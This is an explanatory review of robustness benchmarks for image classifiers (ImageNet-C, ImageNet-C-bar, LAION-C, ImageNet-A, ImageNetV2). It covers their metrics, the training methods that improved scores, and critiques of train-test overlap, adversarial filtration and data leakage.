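Of the two models, the new one is the better choice for use in bad weather because it makes fewer mistakes there. But the relative figure is more useful for judging whether researchers have made progress on robustness itself, beyond making better classifiers.

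Relative mCE is meaningful only alongside the clean error, because a bad classifier has little accuracy to lose. A program that gave every picture the same label would be wrong equally often on clean and corrupted pictures, so its relative mCE would be a perfect 0.

Instead of counting the loss in percentage points, Laugros and colleagues divide accuracy on corrupted pictures by accuracy on clean ones. In the example, the baseline keeps 20 of its 60 points of accuracy, or a third, and the new model keeps 40 of 80, or half. By this measure the new model is more robust, even though both models lose 40 points.

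### The first results

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored published networks trained only on clean ImageNet pictures. The number in a network's name is its number of layers.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
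| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Clean error fell by almost half from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 2015 design that became a standard network for comparisons. The mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but the relative mCE rose slightly, to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from these results that accuracy gains explain most of the gains in corruption robustness. From AlexNet to ResNet, they wrote, "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed".

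The real numbers are close to the worked example. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, AlexNet misclassifies about 79% of pictures. Multiplying ResNet-50's published corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives about 61% for ResNet-50. Corruption raises AlexNet's error rate by about 35 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 37. But ResNet-50 keeps a larger share of its accuracy on clean pictures, about 51% compared with AlexNet's 37%. The finding that robustness barely changed depends on measuring the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

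The average of 105 also combines widely varying results. ResNet-50 loses fewer points of accuracy than AlexNet on five corruptions, including brightness (a relative corruption error of 62) and fog (79). It loses more on the other ten, with the worst results on elastic distortion (146) and JPEG compression (132). Mild corruptions have a large influence on the average. AlexNet loses 13 points to brightness and 49 to impulse noise, so an extra point of error on brightness raises the relative mCE almost four times as much as one on impulse noise.

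Hendrycks and Dietterich also wrote that supposedly "superhuman" classifiers are "decidedly subhuman", based on earlier studies that compared people with networks on noisy, blurred and distorted pictures.

The DenseNet and ResNeXt models in the lower half of the table have relative mCEs well below 100. In a DenseNet, each layer within a block receives the outputs of all the earlier ones, and a ResNeXt splits the work of each block among parallel branches. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but fewer on corrupted ones. ResNeXt-50's clean error is one point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 8.5 points lower, and its relative mCE is 88.6 against 105.0. Clean accuracy therefore can't fully explain how robust these networks are, and this gap led Hendrycks and Dietterich to suggest corruption robustness as a better measure of progress in representation learning.

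Hendrycks and Dietterich also noticed that larger models did better. Going from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161 lowered the relative mCE from 92.8 to 84.6, and going from ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101 lowered it from 88.6 to 80.1. Shrinking a network had the opposite effect. A CondenseNet, a slimmed-down relative of the DenseNet, had a clean error of 26.3%, close to DenseNet-121's, but an mCE of 80.8, and a smaller version had an mCE of 84.6. They suggested that extra capacity and redundancy let big networks "operate more stably" on damaged pictures, but they didn't test this explanation, and two pairs of networks and a few small ones are thin evidence for a general rule. If size alone does help, benchmark scores should improve as the field builds bigger models, even if no one works on robustness.

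Scores have improved a great deal since then, partly through methods designed to improve them. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C error score of 19.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on images without human labels, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor. *VLM-RobustBench* again finds that models with high baseline accuracy tend to have a lower mCE. The project's leaderboard lists mCE and clean error but not relative mCE.

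### ImageNet-P

ImageNet-P, the companion dataset, contains frame sequences in which an object may slide sideways pixel by pixel, tilt slightly or grow a little. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how often a classifier's top prediction changes from one frame to the next and, as with ImageNet-C, divided that rate by AlexNet's. On the sequences that change an object's size, ResNet-18's top prediction changed between neighboring frames 15.6% of the time. This rate measures stability rather than accuracy, since a classifier that gave the same wrong answer on every frame would have a rate of zero. VGG networks do worse than ResNets on corrupted pictures but were sometimes at least as stable.

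## Did better ImageNet-C scores carry over to corruptions outside the test?

Within two years of ImageNet-C's release, researchers had found several ways to lower the mCE of an ordinary ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich had offered mCE as a sign of robustness to corruptions in general, so these gains matter mainly if they carry over to corruptions outside the test. Methods that alter the training images lost a third or more of their gain on a different set of corruptions.

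### Four ways to lower the score

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, trained a ResNet-50 on scrambled copies of its own training pictures. To make a copy, the program sends the picture through three separate chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating it, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of colors. It averages the three results with random weights and blends the average with the original, again in a random proportion. The blending keeps the picture recognizable, which a long single chain of operations might not. The program makes two copies of every picture, and the network trains on the loss

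$$\ell(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\Big)$$

Here $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the class probabilities the network gives for the original picture and the two copies, *M* is their average, and KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The term after λ is zero when the network gives all three pictures the same probabilities. On CIFAR-10-C, random chains alone lowered one network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%, adding blending lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the extra term lowered it to 11.2%.

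AugMix lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4 and the clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50 had the same clean error as the AugMix baseline but an mCE of 76.7, so two copies of one design can differ by about four points, a third of AugMix's gain. AugMix also reduced the typical gap between confidence and actual accuracy, which the mCE doesn't measure, from 23.0% to 8.5% on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over four networks. This improvement is closer than a lower mCE to what Amodei and colleagues had asked for in 2016.

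Another method trains on stylized images, made by repainting ImageNet pictures with the textures of other images. Robert Geirhos and others had found that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, which corruptions easily destroy. Repainting makes texture a poor predictor of the label. In the AugMix comparison, this training reached an mCE of 73.3, but the clean error rose to 27.2%. Combining it with AugMix gave an mCE of 64.9 and a clean error of 25.2%.

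The simplest approach is to train on noisy pictures. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues added Gaussian noise of a tuned strength to half of each training batch. They found that this alone beat almost every earlier method for ResNet-50. They then replaced the fixed noise with a small noise generator, a second network that learns to produce the noise that causes the classifier the most errors. They called this Adversarial Noise Training (ANT). The two networks train in turns, and some of the noise comes from earlier versions of the generator so that the classifier stays resistant to it.

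Rusak and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise, one of the 15 test corruptions, and chose the candidate strengths with ImageNet-C's noise in mind. Hendrycks and Dietterich had discouraged this kind of training. Rusak and colleagues answered that their networks also did better on the corruptions other than noise.

The last method adjusts the network after training. A ResNet-50 contains batch-normalization layers, which rescale each internal number *z* to (*z* − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on the training pictures. Suppose the mean is 2 and the standard deviation 1 on clean pictures, but 1 and 0.5 on pictures with low contrast. The usual rescaling then centers the low-contrast values on −1 with half the normal spread, so the later layers receive numbers on the wrong scale. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider,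 Rusak and colleagues (2020) re-estimated μ and σ on the corrupted pictures, using the old values as a starting point. This requires no labels.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, found that about 32 pictures were enough to adapt a network to a corruption. Their ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%. If the errors shrank evenly across the corruptions, an mCE of 76.7 would drop to about 65. But this is an easier test than ImageNet-C was meant to be, because the network sees examples of the corruption beforehand. A car that drives into fog can collect 32 foggy frames within seconds, but the method has very little to work with when it is given a single strange picture.

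### Why noise training hurts in fog

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves, or low frequencies, carry gradual changes such as a bright sky above dark ground, and narrow waves, or high frequencies, carry edges and grain. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured which frequencies each corruption alters. Natural pictures have most of their energy in low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly, so the noise is strongest relative to the picture at high frequencies. Many blurs also alter high frequencies by removing fine detail, while fog and loss of contrast mostly alter low frequencies.

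Yin and colleagues propose that a network trained on noisy pictures learns to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which makes it more robust to noise but more vulnerable to fog. To test this, they added waves of different frequencies to clean pictures, one at a time, and recorded the network's errors. An ordinary network was fragile at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training made it much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones.

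The ImageNet results fit this account. Yin and colleagues tested 12 of the 15 corruptions, applying them in memory rather than using the compressed files. Noise training raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 57.4%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69% on the three noises but fell from 57% to 47% in fog and from 44% to 36% under reduced contrast. On the nine corruptions that aren't noises, the average rose by only 0.3 points. This is in tension with Rusak and colleagues' claim that noise training helps generally, but the training methods differed. Yin and colleagues added noise to every training picture, while Rusak and colleagues kept half of them clean and carefully tuned the noise strength.

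Frequency doesn't explain everything, since training on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog can hurt accuracy in fog. When Yin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore fine detail without losing much accuracy, but can't do the same with the broad patterns that make up most of a natural image.

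### Measuring how close the training came to the test

The AugMix team removed every operation that they thought overlapped with the test, such as changes to contrast and brightness, and used no blur. However, a picture blended with a shifted copy of itself looks blurred. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one kind of operation at a time, blended in this way, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric operations such as shifts helped a great deal, and color changes didn't help at all.

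They then turned this observation into a measure. They took a network with ordinary training and recorded the numbers in its last hidden layer, $\hat f(x)$, for a set of pictures. Any transformation *t*, whether it comes from training or from the test, gets a position equal to the average change that it causes in those numbers:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Next they drew 100,000 random transformations, *A*, from a training method and found the one closest to the average position of a test corruption *c*:

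$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

They called this the minimal sample distance. They used the closest transformation rather than the average one because a network can perform well on a corruption that it rarely encounters in training. In one experiment, they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was close to zero.

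Mintun and colleagues computed the distance for 512 training schemes, one for every combination of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so schemes closer to a corruption usually made fewer errors on it. Distance was a poor predictor of error for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression.

### ImageNet-C-bar

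If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online. They assembled many candidate sets of ten, all about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinarily trained network, and measured how far each set lay from the nearest ImageNet-C corruptions. The ten that contributed most to the distance became ImageNet-C-bar. They include sparkles, a checkerboard, concentric waves and the light patterns that form under moving water. The group fixed the procedure before looking at any method's score on the result, so they didn't pick corruptions to make particular methods score badly.

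The table gives raw error rates for a ResNet-50, not mCE. AutoAugment applies a mix of operations that a search program chose for clean accuracy. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, and DeepAugment disturbs an image's representation inside another network.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
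| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method still beat ordinary training on the new corruptions. AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian about an eighth, although the two were tied on ImageNet-C. Methods that used many different operations tended to keep more, perhaps because a varied set is more likely to include one that resembles a new corruption.

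Even the remaining gains depend on a few corruption types. Without the checkerboard and one dotted noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be about level with ordinary training (57.3% and 57.2% against 57.4%), and AugMix would be three points ahead. The dotted noise resembles impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues concede that their measure may have wrongly placed the two far apart. Ten corruptions are also a small sample. Mintun and colleagues liken the training operations to a training set and the corruptions to a test set. On that view, ImageNet-C is a test set with 15 examples, and researchers had been tuning their methods on it without a separate test.

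Networks whose robustness came mainly from more data or a different design did not show this pattern. A network pretrained on Instagram pictures had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, and a small vision transformer had a lower error on ImageNet-C-bar (41.1%) than on ImageNet-C (44.5%). This makes it unlikely that ImageNet-C-bar is simply harder.

### Training for conditions that are known in advance

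An engineer could reply that overlap between training and test is a problem only for people comparing methods. A hospital knows its scanners, and a carmaker knows its cars will meet fog. If the conditions are known, it makes sense to train on them.

The evidence largely suggests that they did. Yin and colleagues tested networks on each of 13 CIFAR-10-C corruptions after training them on the other 12. Accuracy on the left-out corruption averaged 92%, compared with 76% after ordinary training, and improved for 12 of the 13. The gains were largest when training included similar corruptions. Accuracy on shot noise, for example, rose from 68% to 93% after training that included two other types of noise. Accuracy rose by less than a point on fog and fell by a point on brightness, though neither had much room to improve. Laugros and colleagues also report that training on a well-chosen set of perturbations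 can protect a network against others. Adding operations to the training set has little downside, since each one needs to appear only rarely.

Training on the test distortions themselves works better still. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large network on the six artificial distortions they tested it on. Its accuracy on pictures redrawn as bent vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%.

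But a list of conditions is easy to get slightly wrong. Light JPEG compression of the noisy pictures removed most of the benefit of Ford and colleagues' noise training. Training for one condition can also make another worse, as it did with noise and fog, so developers have to test on every condition the system may meet, not only those it trained for. And once a network has trained on the test corruptions, its mCE is no longer evidence about unlisted corruptions, which matter most to the 2021 argument about rare events.

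### Newer corruptions and training on the web

ImageNet-C's filters ignore the depth of a scene, but in real fog a distant car fades more than a near one. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) built corruptions that account for the scene's geometry and are therefore more likely to occur in the world. They also included objects that block the view, which Laugros and colleagues had noted that ImageNet-C lacked. Kar and colleagues found that existing models were vulnerable to the new corruptions and that training on these corruptions made models more robust. Using the same transformations for both training and testing, however, creates the overlap that Mintun and colleagues described.

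ImageNet-C scores have since fallen far below the best that these training methods achieved with a ResNet-50. DINOv3's score is less than a third of the 64.9 that AugMix and stylized images reached together. Li and colleagues doubt that such scores still measure robustness to unfamiliar images. The largest vision models train on huge collections of web pictures, many of them blurry, noisy or heavily compressed. They argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are therefore in-distribution for these models, and that a good score may only mean that the model has trained on similar damage.

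The LAION-C paper supports the argument with three findings. A search of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, for the names of the corruptions easily found matching pictures. Modern models score almost equally well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but differ widely on the paper's own benchmark, LAION-C. Measured by features inside a trained network, LAION-C is also farther from the web images than ImageNet-C is, at a distance of about 70 compared with 40.

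The search shows that such pictures exist on the web, but not how much they contribute to the scores. Finding out would require removing them from the training set and retraining the model. Difficulty is also weak evidence, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. LAION-C is very hard even for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, which gets 19.9% right.

LAION-C applies six distortions that seldom occur on the web to ImageNet pictures in 16 broad classes. Besides the vertical lines, they include mosaics made of other pictures, shuffled strips, and layers of stickers or geometric shapes. Web-trained models do much better on these pictures than older networks, which we wouldn't expect if they had only learned to handle familiar corruptions. One large model pretrained on LAION images gets 57.3% right, and the best model tested, from a family called EVA, gets 67.5%. Among 40 models,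 ImageNet-C and LAION-C rank about five out of six pairs in the same order. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected pictures. The strong models are also larger and have newer designs, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement is due to the web data.

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people, who saw each picture for two and a half seconds. They averaged 47.0%, and the best scored 55.2%. The best models therefore do better than people on this test overall, the reverse of what Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in 2019. The models' largest leads came on distortions that cover the object or change its lighting. The stickers hide about two thirds of the object at the lowest intensity and more than 90% at the highest, and Li and colleagues think the models get many of these pictures right from the small parts of the background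 that remain visible. Relying on background raises the score here, but it would also lead a classifier to call a sea turtle on a beach a tortoise.

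## What does ImageNet-A measure, with images chosen to fool a classifier?

ImageNet-A also tests whether a classifier depends on the background, but with unaltered photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues thought ImageNet's test pictures might be too easy, because a classifier can classify many of them correctly from simple cues such as the background. So they built ImageNet-A by adversarial filtration, discarding every photograph that a standard classifier got right.

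### How the filter works

ImageNet-A uses 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that any mix-up between two of them would be a serious error. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals more about a classifier's faults than confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. The dataset leaves out classes whose objects have changed a lot since 2012, such as "iPod", and classes that often form the background of a picture, such as "valley".

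1. They downloaded photographs by user label or tag from sites including iNaturalist, where people post pictures of animals and plants, and Flickr. ImageNet's own test set was too small a source, because in some classes no picture would have survived the next step.
2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of every photograph. One version had extra training on the 200 classes, and the other was the ordinary network with its remaining 800 outputs ignored. They deleted a photograph if either network got any crop right, or if either gave the true class more than 15% confidence.
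3. Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were very common, so they kept at most 15 photographs of each.
4. Graduate students who had memorized the classes picked clear photographs that showed only one class. Building ImageNet-A and its companion ImageNet-O took them several months.

The dragonfly class started with 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. Filtering with the two networks left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions left 1,452. The students selected 80 of these and could have selected hundreds more with more time.

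The finished dataset has 7,500 photographs, or about 38 per class. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students can label about 90% of them correctly. They also measured distances between datasets in the features of a trained network, and found that ImageNet-A is about 50 from ImageNet's validation set, while ImageNet's validation and test sets are about 1 apart.

A classifier that scores near zero on ImageNet-A may still classify most photographs from Flickr or iNaturalist correctly, since the filter removed 89% of the dragonfly images. The 2021 argument about rare errors depends on both hard cases and an estimate of how often they occur, but the dataset supplies only the hard cases.

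### What raised accuracy and what didn't

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and it classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A images correctly. Random guessing among the 200 classes would get 0.5%, and ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on ImageNet's own images of the same classes.

Data augmentation helped little. The best method, CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training picture into another, reached 7.3% accuracy, a gain of about five points. The methods that had done well on ImageNet-C did worse than CutMix. AugMix reached 3.8%, and training on stylized images added only 0.13 points to the baseline. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny pixel changes, lowered accuracy to 1.68%. So a large gain on artificial corruptions can come with almost no gain on difficult natural photographs.

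More labeled data helped somewhat more. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images as ImageNet-1K, reached 11.41% accuracy. But pretraining on Places365, a large collection of scenes, left accuracy at 1.56%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned the baseline network on 80% of ImageNet-A's photographs and tested it on the other 20%, where it still got less than 2% right. Fine-tuning on LAION-C's distortions, by contrast, nearly solved them. One likely reason for the difference is that ImageNet-A's photographs share no single distortion that a network could learn to undo. Another is that 80% of the set is only about 30 photographs per class.

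Changing the network's design had the largest effect. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, got 6.1%, and replacing its building blocks with the multi-scale Res2Net v1b design raised this to 22.4%. DeiT-base got 28.2%. It is a vision transformer, which doesn't use convolutions, the small sliding filters that ResNets are built on. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better designs were a promising path to robustness. But some of DeiT's lead may come from its training, which includes Mixup, an augmentation method that added more than four points to a ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the extra data only with a ResNet-50, which may be too small to make full use of 14 million pictures.

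### Dependence on the filtering network

The ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0% on ImageNet-A because the filter removed every image that network classified correctly. A newly trained copy scores 2.17%, but it has the same design and training data as the filter network. ImageNet-A therefore can't fairly compare ResNet-50 with other networks.

Filtering for images that fool one classifier also affects how other networks score. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Taori, Dave and colleagues, tested 204 ImageNet models and compared their accuracy on ImageNet-A with their accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same classes. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary pictures do little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on ordinary pictures brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. On shifted datasets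 without this filtering, the initial loss of accuracy was smaller, but later models closed the gap slowly. The paper concluded that adversarial filtration doesn't necessarily produce a harder shift, and noted that a text benchmark built by filtration had been solved by a new model within two months.

Below the bend, ImageNet-A scores don't rank models sensibly. AlexNet gets 1.77% accuracy, while ResNet-18, which makes far fewer errors on clean images, gets 1.15%.

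Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the errors transfer to models not used in the filtering. The strength of this reply depends on how many mistakes the models share. Suppose two networks each misclassify 100 of the same 1,000 photographs, and we keep only the first network's 100 errors. The second network would get about 90 of those right if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, and none if they were the same. DenseNet-121 has a different design from ResNet-50 and nearly the same clean accuracy, but its accuracy on ImageNet-A is only 2.16%, so the two networks share nearly all of these mistakes.

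This is good evidence that the photographs are hard for networks of that generation in general, but weaker evidence about later models. DeiT-base, a transformer, still failed on more than 70% of the photographs, so many errors transferred to it, but far fewer than to the earlier networks. A model with different weaknesses might do well on ImageNet-A and still fail on photographs filtered against that model.

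### Background and object size

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and noticed that the networks associated snow with shovels, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. A classifier predicted a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different frames of a swimming alligator.

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) examines how much of the difficulty comes from such backgrounds. Li and colleagues found that backgrounds in ImageNet-A tend to be larger, more cluttered and more unusual than those in ImageNet. Many of the foxes are tiny, and some of the stingrays are lying on a shore. They also drew heat maps of the regions that most influenced a network's predictions on 100 random photographs. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, these regions did not overlap the object.

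Li and colleagues tested the idea by building classifiers into object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture and label each one. They trained the detectors on ImageNet pictures whose objects already had boxes, and took the label with the highest confidence as the answer. With the same input size, a network called ResNeXt-101 had 7.4% accuracy on ImageNet-A as an ordinary classifier and 22.3% inside a detector. The strongest network they tested was EfficientNet-B7, trained with a method called AdvProp that adds adversarial examples to the training set. Its accuracy rose from 44.7% to 54.0%.

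Volunteers then cropped the photographs by hand. They discarded 127 that showed several classes or an object they couldn't recognize even when they knew the label. One photograph labeled "ambulance", for example, contained no ambulance. On the remaining 7,373, cropping raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 38.1% to 49.3%, and that of the version trained with AdvProp from 44.7% to 59.6%.

Cropping also enlarges the object, because the software resizes every picture to the network's input size. To separate this effect from that of removing the background, Li and colleagues fed ResNet-50 crops in which the object was about as large as in the original photograph. Accuracy rose from 0% to 16.9%, and it reached 25.2% when the crops were enlarged to the normal input size. They attributed the first 17 points mainly to removing the background, and the other 8 to size. But ResNet-50 is a poor choice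 for this test, because the filter had forced its score to zero and no change to the photographs could lower it. EfficientNet-B7's gain of 11 points is better evidence, since that model wasn't used in the filtering.

*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that four modified ResNets scored 12% to 14% on ImageNet-A with images 224 pixels wide, and 19% to 22% with images 320 pixels wide. The paper suggests this is because objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller than those in ImageNet. Part of the score therefore reflects how much detail a network receives.

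It is debatable whether this makes ImageNet-A a worse test. Li and colleagues agree that an ideal classifier should tolerate unusual backgrounds and small objects, and they object outright only to photographs with several objects. They add that in practice a classifier is often part of a larger system that locates objects first. For such a system, ImageNet-A exaggerates the problem. But a classifier that works alone and mistakes a stingray on a beach for something else has the weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to expose.

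Background and object size don't fully explain why classifiers do badly on ImageNet-A. Li and colleagues built a cleaner set, ImageNet-A-Plus, by removing photographs with very small objects and cropping the rest so that each object filled about as much of the frame as in ImageNet. They then filtered the crops with ResNet-50 again, which left 3,286 images. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp got 49.6% of these right. Two people who had trained on the classes got 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. Two people is a very small number, but their skill alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 25 points.

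Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, found a similar remainder in object detectors. They ran a detector called EfficientDet-D7 on a large collection of photographs and, after human checks, kept 7,934 on which it was confidently wrong. The detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding and labeling objects, was 53.4 on a standard test and 13.6 on these photographs. When they replaced the backgrounds, the detectors' labels hardly changed. The mistakes came from the objects themselves, such as a shark whose fin looks like the tail of an airplane. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, since a detector can find the right region and still mislabel what is in it.

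Lau and colleagues also concluded that newer detectors were no more robust than older ones, because EfficientDet-D7 scored 13.5, about the same as the much older Faster R-CNN. But the photographs were selected using EfficientDet-D7, which lowers its score. The smaller EfficientDet-D4 scored 15.0, despite doing worse on the standard test.

### Scores since 2021

By 2020, EfficientNet-L2, trained by a method called Noisy Student, had scored 83.7% on ImageNet-A, according to Li and colleagues. It learned from pictures that an earlier model had labeled automatically. Taori and colleagues identify these as Google's internal collection of 300 million images, while Li and colleagues describe them as 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. The network was also much larger than a ResNet-50. So Hendrycks and colleagues found only a small benefit from extra data partly because they tested it on a small scale.

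*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for the later models in the table. These models learn from pictures paired with text and classify a picture by finding the class name that matches it best.

| Model | Year | Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 1.3 million | 2.2% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| DeiT-base | 2020 | 1.3 million | 28.2% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
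| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 2019 | 1.3 million | 44.7% | Li and colleagues |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | 2019 | About 300 million | 83.7% | Li and colleagues |
| BASIC | 2021 | 6.6 billion | 85.6% | Bolya and colleagues |
| CoCa | 2022 | 4.8 billion | 90.2% | Bolya and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 2025 | 10 billion | 90.5% | Bolya and colleagues |
| Perception Encoder (largest) | 2025 | 5.4 billion | 92.6% | Bolya and colleagues |

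The best models thus score slightly above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their students. The Perception Encoder does better on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet's validation set, where it gets 85.4%, though the validation set has five times as many classes to confuse. A simple classifier trained on DINOv3's features scores nearly as high as the Perception Encoder on ImageNet-A.

Data alone doesn't explain the rise, since the Perception Encoder had about half as many training images as SigLIP 2. Model size helps. The smallest Perception Encoder, with about 90 million parameters in its vision part, gets 62.4% on ImageNet-A, and the largest, with 1.9 billion, gets 92.6%, though the larger versions also receive more detailed pictures. Bolya and colleagues changed the training recipe step by step while keeping the data and the amount of computation fixed. Adding a final stage with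 higher-resolution pictures raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and average accuracy over six test sets, including ImageNet-A, by 1.4 points. Further training on 22 million captioned videos raised ImageNet-A accuracy from 91.2% to 92.6% and barely changed ImageNet accuracy.

Researchers still use the dataset. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a paper on vision-language models' resistance to adversarial attacks, includes it among its test sets. But the best models score above 90%, and Li and colleagues judged 127 of its photographs unsuitable, so it can do little to distinguish between strong models.

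The high scores may also be partly due to leakage. Li and colleagues warned in 2021 that extra training data from the internet may come from the same sources as ImageNet-A. Its photographs were on public sites, labeled or tagged by the people who posted them. A model trained on billions of captioned web pictures may have trained on some of these photographs with their correct labels.

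## What made image classifiers more robust to natural shifts?

Unlike ImageNet-A, several test sets use real images that were not chosen because a classifier got them wrong. On these sets, a model's clean accuracy largely predicts its accuracy under shift, and few methods designed for robustness have done better than predicted. The largest gains came from training on different images.

### Test sets made of real images

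Researchers call a distribution shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if a program altered existing images, as in ImageNet-C. Studies of ImageNet classifiers often use four natural test sets.

- ImageNetV2, the re-collected test set, differs from the original only in small things, such as which workers checked the pictures.
- ObjectNet has photographs of real objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
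- ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches, which keep an object's shape but lose its color and most of its texture.
- ImageNet-R's renditions, such as paintings and toys, have textures that differ from those in photographs.

To build ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Crowd workers kept the images that showed the right object, and graduate students checked the results. ImageNet-R also includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two datasets overlap.

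### How large is the drop on ImageNetV2?

Recht and colleagues found that models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet pictures. They had tried to make the two sets equally hard by matching their selection frequencies, the share of about ten crowd workers who agreed that a picture showed its class. For example, if 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range.

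The matching rule strongly affected the result. Recht and colleagues built two other test sets from the same candidate pool. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set when they took the pictures with the highest selection frequencies, and 3.2 points lower when they sampled from all pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching had failed. Ten votes give a noisy estimate of the share of workers who would select a picture. A photograph that half of all workers would select gets at least eight votes out of ten about 5% of the time. The unfiltered Flickr pool had many more such photographs than ImageNet, whose builders had already removed most of them. A Flickr picture with eight votes was therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with eight votes to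 have received them by chance, so the new set ended up with harder pictures.

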